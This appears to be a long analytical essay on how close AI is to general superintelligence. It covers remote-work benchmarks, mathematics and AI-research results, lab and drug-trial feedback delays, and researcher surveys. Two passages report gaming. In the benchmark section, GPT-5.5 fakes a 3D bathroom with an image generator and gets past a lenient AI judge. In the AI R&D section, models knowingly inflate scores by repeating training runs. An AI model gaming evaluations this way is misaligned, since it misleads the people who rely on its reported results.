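AI Futures Project's simulation uses remote jobs as its test of general ability, so results on paid remote work are the closest available measure of how far current AI is from passing it. The most demanding benchmark of such work is the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its 240 projects, which come from freelancers on Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound effects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept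 it.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer figures of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) puts the best result at 16.1% and dates it to July 2026. On a benchmark of this size, chance alone could move the 15.8% figure by about five percentage points either way.

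This sixfold rise overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the testers also gave the newer models better software, a second agent to criticise their work, and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30 at the launch. An employer could do the same, so the newer figures are still a fair measure of what AI can do.

On this benchmark, longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, so time horizons are not a useful measure of AI ability here. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person may do quickly. The Center for AI Safety says today's agents are still weakest at operating professional software. METR found the same weakness more than a year earlier, so rapid progress in coding has not removed it.

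The benchmark also provides direct evidence of the evaluation problem, the lack of reliable measures of success to train on. The testers built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models, but it was more lenient than they were on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the humans passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges are bad at using for the same reason AI workers are.

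A company that trained a model against this judge would probably get more fake bathrooms. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help developers tell which of two training methods works better.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, produces a different ranking. On a version called GDPval-AA v2, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points, over 100 more than Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. But Opus 5 was worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts. The GDPval-AA scores are Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Under the usual formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them. Because the ratings compare models with each other, they don't show how close either model is to the best professional.

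Neither benchmark covers a complete job. The main criticism in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) is that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a digital profession. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or waiting a long time for results. Feedback is slowest in these parts of remote work, and a general superintelligence would have to excel at them too.

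In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) came closer to testing AI on a real job by using tasks from their own organisation, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the scoring guide. Epoch AI's Anson Ho had tried a smaller version in February, and AI had failed every task. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI does better on benchmarks than in real work. Developers sometimes train for the benchmark. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do.

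All these tests measure whether AI is as good as a competent worker. A general superintelligence would have to surpass the best professionals by a wide margin. The rise from 2.5% to about 16% in nine months is fast, but it is progress towards ordinary competence, so it is weak evidence of how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

### Mathematics ahead of AI research

In the AI 2027 sequence, AI becomes superintelligent at AI research before any other field. Chan and colleagues, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success.

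Mathematics has even clearer measures of success, and AI got further there first. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of what computers can approximate. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Cybersecurity may be another field where AI advanced early, since OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

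AI had much less success at inventing a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked for a new way to improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Because Sol's method made training much slower, the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

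Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Records of their reasoning show that they knew the repeats would have this effect. An SIAR is supposed to learn ten times as much from each experiment as the best human does, but these models learned nothing from the repeats.

Newer models did better, but they probably already knew the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original paper, so the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

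This is one test with one target, which Epoch AI picked knowing it had been a success. Most human researchers probably wouldn't have invented it in 3,000 hours either. The mathematical results are also famous successes, and OpenAI spent about a hundred years of agent time on fluid flow alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the same system, with the same resources, would be superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at AI research.

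But other tests suggest the same thing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When Prime Intellect let several models run research projects on their own, none produced a fundamentally new method, though the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results.

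AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By November, METR had finished an investigation of Anthropic with unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

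Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would fit the AI 2027 sequence well even though current models are poor inventors, because the feedback loop only requires research to get faster.

The results in mathematics are harder to fit with the assumption about transfer. Mathematics and AI research both reward long chains of reasoning, and many people are good at both. If supremacy in one demanding field led to supremacy in most others, AI that could settle century-old conjectures should have been close to it in AI research. Instead, AI seems to have advanced fastest where it could check its answers most quickly. A computer can check a formal proof in far less time than it takes to learn whether a training method works, and a training run takes much less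 time than a lawsuit.

If AI continues to master fields in that order, the fields left when an SIAR arrives will mostly have slower or less reliable feedback than AI research. AI would already have mastered mathematics and much of programming, so the last step would cover fewer but harder fields. But an SIAR, unlike a system that only proves theorems, would have learned to work with noisy and expensive experiments, so its skills might transfer better than mathematical ability has.

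The order of fields may also become less distinct. AI is already speeding up research that people still direct, and if the improvements reach many fields, an SIAR could start with fewer weaknesses than AI 2027 assumes. Part of METR's evidence is that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, so the gains extend across many benchmarks, though it is less clear that they extend to complete jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the two models at the top of the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

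## Cases where AI had to learn from the physical world

In some fields, AI can check an answer only by waiting for results from a laboratory, a robot or a patient. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no such wait because it learned board games by practising inside a computer. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, learned to predict protein shapes from measurements that had taken laboratories half a century to make. Projects reported in 2026 fall between these extremes. In one automated laboratory, supplies, repairs and scheduling took far more time than the biology, but a drug trial has to last as long as the effect it measures.

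### Unlimited games and fifty years of measurements

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but no human games to study. It began by playing random moves against itself. For each position, its neural network produces a probability *p* for every possible move and a forecast *v* of the result. A search then explores 800 continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, *π*. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this error, plus a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large:

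*error* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

Here, *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The first part of the formula trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to predict what the search would find without running it. Better predictions make the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

| Game | Games against itself | Total training time | Time to overtake a leading program |
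|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours |

AlphaZero's training games ran on about 5,000 specialised chips, and another 64 trained the network. At an hour per game, the chess games alone would have taken 5,000 years to play one after another. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

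This was possible because the rules of a game are enough to simulate play perfectly and determine who won. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go and chess but trained a separate network for each game, so skill at one didn't need to transfer to the other. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) could master other professions in the same way, without any transfer of skill, if it had simulators as good as the rules of chess.

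Nobody had such a simulator for proteins. Physicists understand the forces that fold a protein into its shape, but calculating their effects atom by atom was far too slow to produce training examples. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2020 system, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. It also used large collections of protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. The training took a few weeks, but a laboratory could take months or years to work out a single structure. AlphaZero played about 260 games of chess for every measured structure AlphaFold 2 had.

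AlphaFold therefore depended on slow experiments, but other people had already done them, so an AI that took up protein folding today would need weeks for training rather than decades to collect data. Other fields can offer the same shortcut only if they have a similar public archive, with many measurements of the same quantity in a standard form. Few fields are as well supplied as protein science. Chemists, for example, seldom publish failed reactions, so an AI that read all the chemistry literature would still know much less about what doesn't work than about what does.

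### Protein designs from a general-purpose model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the example of a small protein meant to attach to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to search for shapes and amino acids that would make that fit possible.

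GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets, starting from the targets' three-dimensional structures. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. According to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site oaoage, 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one bound to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells.

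RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, as 凤凰网 points out. Targets differ widely, so this comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that the general model now outperforms the specialised one. GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a working protein. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments still bound.

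A success rate of 11% would be a serious obstacle if a laboratory had to test one design at a time. But laboratories test designs in batches. If each design succeeds with probability *h*, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With *h* at 10.9%, a batch of 20 designs has a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. If Onava tested equal numbers for each target, about one in 64 TrkA designs succeeded, and a batch would need almost 150 designs for the same chance. A larger batch costs more but takes hardly any longer, because the laboratory can make and test all the proteins together, typically in a few weeks. Testing in parallel therefore compensates for weak judgment, so an AI can get useful results in a field before it understands the field very well.

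Computer tests can't yet replace the laboratory. On MotifBench, which tests whether models can design proteins that contain a specified structure, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But a program scored these designs, and nobody has confirmed the result experimentally. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it wrote that computer-only tests are often of limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

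GPT-6's other results show that a general model can pick up some skills in protein science but not others. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 succeeded on 93% of tests of how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 50% for a specialised model, although the models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers. GPT-6.2 also scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. But the models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which AlphaFold learned to do from the Protein Data Bank. Reading about proteins and reasoning well evidently didn't replace training on measured structures. An SIAR could provide that training quickly, because the Protein Data Bank already exists.

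The laboratory work in this case mostly delayed proof of which designs worked. GPT-6.2 had finished its designs before Onava made any of them, and the tests showed people which ones to keep. Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine. Later tests have to show whether the protein binds to anything else, stays intact, has the intended effect and is safe. But nine in ten designs failed, so the model still has a lot to learn, and each batch of results could become training data for the next round.

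### An automated laboratory

GPT-5 did learn from repeated rounds of experiments in an earlier project. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected it to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Its task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The recipe combines DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria and many other ingredients that affect one another. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness.

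A round of experiments worked like this:

1. GPT-5 filled in plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each, alongside reference samples.
2. A program rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

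| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Nothing major |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Supplied better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and a paper describing the best existing recipe |
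| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Nothing major |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning against a list written by experts |

The laboratory tried about 36,000 recipes in six months, including follow-up tests. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

Very little of the six months went on waiting for biology. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3% of the total. A simple formula separates the two kinds of delay:

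*T* = *R* × (*e* + *d*)

*R* is the number of rounds, *e* is how long an experiment takes, and *d* is the time everything else takes per round, such as preparing ingredients, waiting for equipment and fixing faults. In this project, *R* was 6, *e* was less than a day and *d* averaged about 29 days. If a company had enough robots and incubators to run each round's plates together, and cut *d* to one day, the same six rounds would take 11 days.

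The formula also implies that better scientific judgment would save time only if it let the AI reach the answer in fewer rounds of experiments, by learning more from each set of results before choosing the next. Earlier calculations in this debate assume that a superhuman researcher would need fewer experiments, but when a laboratory can run thousands at once, leaving out nine tenths of them mainly saves money.

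The evidence that GPT-5 has such judgment is mixed. Before it had seen the paper on the best existing recipe, it proposed several of the ingredients behind that recipe's low cost. Only two of its 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, a unit error left every well with nothing but two kinds of sugar. In the first three rounds, a second AI, told to act as the head of the laboratory, scored the designs in advance, but Smith and colleagues could not establish that its scores predicted success. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, so running only the high-scoring designs would have missed them.

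People also did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous laboratory" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions and loaded and unloaded materials. When GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures were giving very different results, the staff tested the solutions by hand. They diluted some ingredients and changed others that were forming solids. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after people had changed so many things at once that nobody can tell how much of it was due to GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the practical details of laboratory work still need experienced operators.

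Some of what the system learned applied only to the green protein. Smith and colleagues used one of the new recipes to make 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine, so the remaining proteins may need their own recipes. A company with enough equipment could search for those recipes in parallel.

Unlike Onava's tests, these experiments delayed the ability itself. GPT-5 couldn't have written the best recipe on the first day, because nobody knew it and the system had to find it by experiment. But only days or weeks of delay were necessary. Most of the actual delay came from work that an SIAR could help to organise. Smith and colleagues also say that the laboratory produces enough data to train a model by reinforcement learning, so the model itself could learn from the experiments instead of relying on notes about them.

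### A drug trial that has to last a year

Trials in patients are much harder to speed up. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs.

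*英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics. The patients receive either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The main measure is how quickly their lung capacity declines. Doctors also record how long the disease takes to get worse.

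Patients' treatment years overlap, so adding hospitals would shorten recruitment but not treatment. One year is more than six times the 58 days that the AI 2027 calculation allows for the whole last step. If a forecaster counted a single wait of this kind as work that AI can't speed up, the last step would take over a year.

Enrolling more patients could shorten the treatment period somewhat. Suppose the drug's benefit builds up steadily and the random error in measuring lung capacity stays the same. After 13 weeks, the difference between the two groups would be a quarter of what it is after 52. The number of patients needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the trial would need 16 times as many, or about 5,100. It would be hard to find that many patients with a rare disease. Even then, the shorter trial couldn't reveal side effects that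 appear in the tenth month or show whether the benefit lasts.

Better measurements might help more. If an AI found a change in the blood that reliably predicted lung decline a year later, doctors could stop some trials early. But someone would first have to confirm the prediction in patients whose later condition is known. Old trials may contain that evidence for an established type of drug, but they may not for a drug that acts in a new way.

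The trial is nevertheless little evidence of when AI will become better than people at designing drugs. Insilico chose the molecule years ago, and the trial will show only whether that molecule works. Human pharmacologists don't know the result either. To surpass the best of them, an AI has to predict such results better than they do, and it can practise on thousands of finished trials. Its developers could hide the outcome of an old trial and compare the AI's forecast with the experts', if the outcome wasn't in its training data. Waiting for the rentosertib result therefore delays proving and using a product. It would delay the AI's ability only if surpassing human pharmacologists depended on facts about the human body that no past trial has revealed.

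### How robots learn

Developers have trained robots on a large scale both in simulation and in the real world. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The simulator kept changing the cube's size, weight and friction, so that the real cube would be one more variation. The hand succeeded with 20% of the most thoroughly scrambled cubes. Simulation has worked better for walking than for handling cloth, food or cables. Walking mostly requires a good model of the robot's body and the ground, while the movements of soft or flexible materials are difficult to simulate.

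For such tasks, companies collect recordings of people guiding robots or performing the actions themselves. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A year later, its competitor Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours and said it was adding 10,000 a week. One person working full time would need about 135 years to record 270,000 hours, but 10,000 people could do it in less than a week. Most of the recording can happen at the same time, so the number of rounds hardly matters. The limits are equipment, wages and the variety of places where people record.

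Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University trained robots on simple tasks such as pouring water and found that success in unfamiliar places rose as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Repeating the task in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time somewhere new. Physical Intelligence found in 2025 that after training in about 100 homes, its next model did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a model trained there.

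Under a power law, early improvements take relatively little data, but high reliability takes far more. If ten times as many training locations halve the failure rate, reducing failures from 20% to 10% takes ten times as many locations, and reducing them to 2.5% takes a thousand times as many. This may be one reason robots can perform impressively in demonstrations but, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index, still struggle in unstructured settings.

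The need to collect data delays robots' physical dexterity, but most forecasters don't count dexterity as part of the final step. It matters indirectly, because a company may want robots to run the experiments from which its AI learns. The Ginkgo laboratory suggests that fairly simple robots would often be enough. Its arms and tracks moved standard plates between fixed instruments, which doesn't require the dexterity needed to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

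### Whether the wait delays the ability or its use

| Case | Source of feedback | Time per round | Can trials run in parallel? | Is there a simulator? | What the wait delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Results of its own games | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Yes, a perfect one | Almost nothing |
| AlphaFold | Archived measurements | None during training; months or years for each original structure | Yes, many laboratories contributed | None fast and accurate enough | The ability, but mostly before the project began |
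| GPT-6 protein designs | Binding tests | Typically a few weeks | Yes | Partial | Mainly proof and use |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Brightness of a test protein | 20 hours of incubation; about a month in practice | Yes | None used | The ability, by days or weeks |
| Rentosertib | Patients' lung capacity | 52 weeks, plus recruitment | Yes, across patients | None good enough | Proof and use of one drug |
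| Robots | Recordings and real attempts | Minutes per attempt | Yes, with enough robots | Good for walking, weaker for handling objects | The ability, but outside the last step |

In every row, trials can run in parallel, so the length of one round matters more than the number of trials. The 58 days in the AI 2027 calculation are enough for up to 69 consecutive 20-hour experiments, but only two or three rounds at the pace of Ginkgo's last three, which together took two months. AI Futures Project's later definition allows three months of preparation for a job, which adds one or two rounds at Ginkgo's pace. Neither period is long enough for the year-long trial.

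A field can therefore fit into a short last step if its records are good or if its experiments take hours or days. This includes much of biochemistry and any branch of engineering in which a few weeks of testing can answer most of the important questions. Two months is not long enough to build and debug a large robotic laboratory, so the company would need to own one already or rent one, as OpenAI in effect did from Ginkgo.

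No one could gather data on long-term effects in patients in that time, however much they spent. But human experts lack this data too, so an AI could still surpass them by reasoning better from what both know, unless the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe prevents this.

The AI would be at a disadvantage in fields where experts have seen slow outcomes and never written them down. A plant breeder who has watched forty harvests may recognise a promising seedling without being able to explain how. An AI could interview the breeder and study photographs and yield records, but in three months it could follow most crops through one generation at best. Even with enough land for a million plants, it would see only one season's weather. The Ginkgo staff had practical knowledge of this kind about which solutions would clog or form solids, but an AI with access to the laboratory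 could acquire it quickly because a new test takes an afternoon.

When feedback is slow, an AI can also become superhuman well before anyone can confirm it. A model might predict the ten-year effects of drugs better than any pharmacologist, and its accuracy on old trials could give its developers good reason to think so. But for drugs unlike any tested before, the developers would have to wait most of the ten years to find out whether they were right.

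## What surveyed researchers and forecasters expect

Surveyed AI researchers mostly agree about how AI research will become automated but disagree about what happens next. Hardly anyone has asked them how long an AI that surpasses everyone at AI research would take to surpass everyone at everything else. Since 2012, surveys have covered a related interval, from AI that matches people to AI that far exceeds them. The median answer has been a 10% chance that this interval lasts two years or less.

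### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits.

Seventeen interviewees described much the same path, in which AI becomes excellent at coding and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged after that point. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data.

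Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. A former company researcher attributed the split to people inside the labs having watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample was so small that a few more company employees could have changed the overall result.

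None of the 14 prepared questions was about the last step, but several people commented on it. One company researcher said that self-improvement seems to improve "all capabilities across the board", which is close to what AI 2027 assumes. Another pointed out that AI companies know far less about every other field than about AI, and so expected them to sell access to their models. A PhD student expected milestones in biology and chemistry to take longer because laboratory tests can last months or years.

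A startup founder thought AI would have to become more evenly capable across fields before it could really improve itself, because a weakness in any necessary skill would hold it back. In that case, much of the final step would be complete before a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) existed.

### The workshop at Georgetown

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a day-and-a-half workshop that came closer to addressing the question. AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts took part, and Toner and colleagues wrote up the discussion.

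Participants had four pictures of automated AI research. In the first, each improvement speeds up the next until AI is far more capable than people. In the second, AI automates a growing share of the work, but its abilities level off anyway. In the third, a few tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. A superintelligent AI researcher appears soon only in the first picture. Many people who doubt the AI 2027 sequence therefore have no particular view about its final step.

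Participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would transfer to other fields. Some found it self-evident that an AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would fall far short unless companies paid to collect data and adapt the AI to each new field. In their view, a company could fully automate its own research and still lack the data to make its systems useful elsewhere.

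Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to how much data the AI needs to learn a new task and how often it has to see the result of one experiment before it can design the next. If it needs little data and can practise in simulators or automated laboratories, it could become general very quickly. Otherwise there will be a lag, which might give governments time to respond.

The workshop report doesn't say how many people were on each side. It also warns that new evidence may not change their minds. For example, someone who expects slow progress might point out that AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, while someone who expects fast progress might blame the software that connects the AI to the computer. More than a year later, AI research had sped up considerably but agents were still weakest at operating professional software, so both groups could still defend their positions.

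### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The longest record of opinion comes from surveys of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report answers from 170 people to a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to assume that AI could do most professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30.

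Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a similar question in October 2023, when they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their starting point was much more demanding, namely unaided AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had used the same definition.

| Survey | People who answered | Starting point | Median chance of vastly superhuman AI within 2 years | Within 30 years |
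|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Typical human level in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | About 214 | Better than human workers at every task | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 371 | Better than human workers at every task | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | About 282 | Better than human workers at every task | 10% | 60% |

These answers imply a much longer wait than the forecasters at AI Futures Project expect. If the chance of the transition were the same every year, a 60% chance within 30 years would mean about 3% a year, and a 50% chance within 23 years. This estimate is rough because the medians don't describe any one person's beliefs. Lifland's medians suggest about nine months from AI that equals top experts to general superintelligence.

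The survey question also starts from a different point than the last step. The AI in the question has already mastered every profession, while an SIAR might be a poor lawyer, so the survey leaves out the part of the step that people disagree about most. But an SIAR would also be far better at AI research than a machine that only slightly outperforms human workers, so it could make the remaining progress faster. Because these differences have opposite effects on the time needed, the answers can't be converted into an estimate of how long the last step would take.

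The two-year figure is also suspiciously constant. The median stayed at 10% between the first survey and the second, even though the starting point rose from a typical human in most professions to better than workers at everything. It also stayed at 10% between 2022 and 2023, when the researchers' date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Many respondents were probably expressing a general feeling that two years is too soon, rather than estimating how far the starting point is from superintelligence.

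The results also depend on who answers. In the 2012–13 survey, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90% for the 30-year question, while the 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors who replied gave 50%.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues also asked in two ways when AI would reach human level. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The researchers told both groups to consider when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt the machines.

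| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The answers for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, because occupations are made up of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap of more than 60 years in the 2016 survey too, with respondents putting the automation of all labour 122 years away.

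Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task". Respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. The occupation group also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

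This last explanation matters for any definition of superintelligence that includes "every" cognitive task. People who picture typical tasks when they hear the phrase will give an earlier date than people who look for the hardest job. AI Futures Project's newer definition should be less affected, because it leaves out manual work and lets the AI fail at 5% of remote jobs. The 69-year gap is still not an estimate of how long the hardest jobs will remain unautomated, because different people answered the two questions and may have understood them differently.

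The jobs that respondents named were most often in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). Some respondents may have overrated their own profession. But if computer scientists really are among the last people AI can replace, an AI that surpassed them could already do most other jobs, as Erdil and Barnett argue.

A more recent survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found a similar contrast. In it, 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. Among employees of Anthropic, which published the survey, the figures were 91% and over half. People find it easier to imagine AI making a great discovery than doing all the ordinary parts of a job they know well.

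Results also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do "every task", the answers implied 17 years, but when they gave respondents a year and asked for the probability, the answers implied 34. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers and showing how widely individuals differ, since a single date hides both the gap between those answers and the disagreement among respondents.

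AI Impacts has since published a 2024 edition of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its headline describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### How well people have predicted AI so far

The 2023 respondents expected some milestones much too late. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. AI did so in 2026. The 2050 forecast was also hard to reconcile with their date of 2047 for AI to be able to do every task.

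In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

This is a reason to distrust the late dates in older surveys, and perhaps the 10% figure too. It is a weaker reason to believe the last step will be short, because someone who correctly predicts next year's test scores can still be wrong about what follows from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected human-level AI later.

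### Forecasts in late 2026

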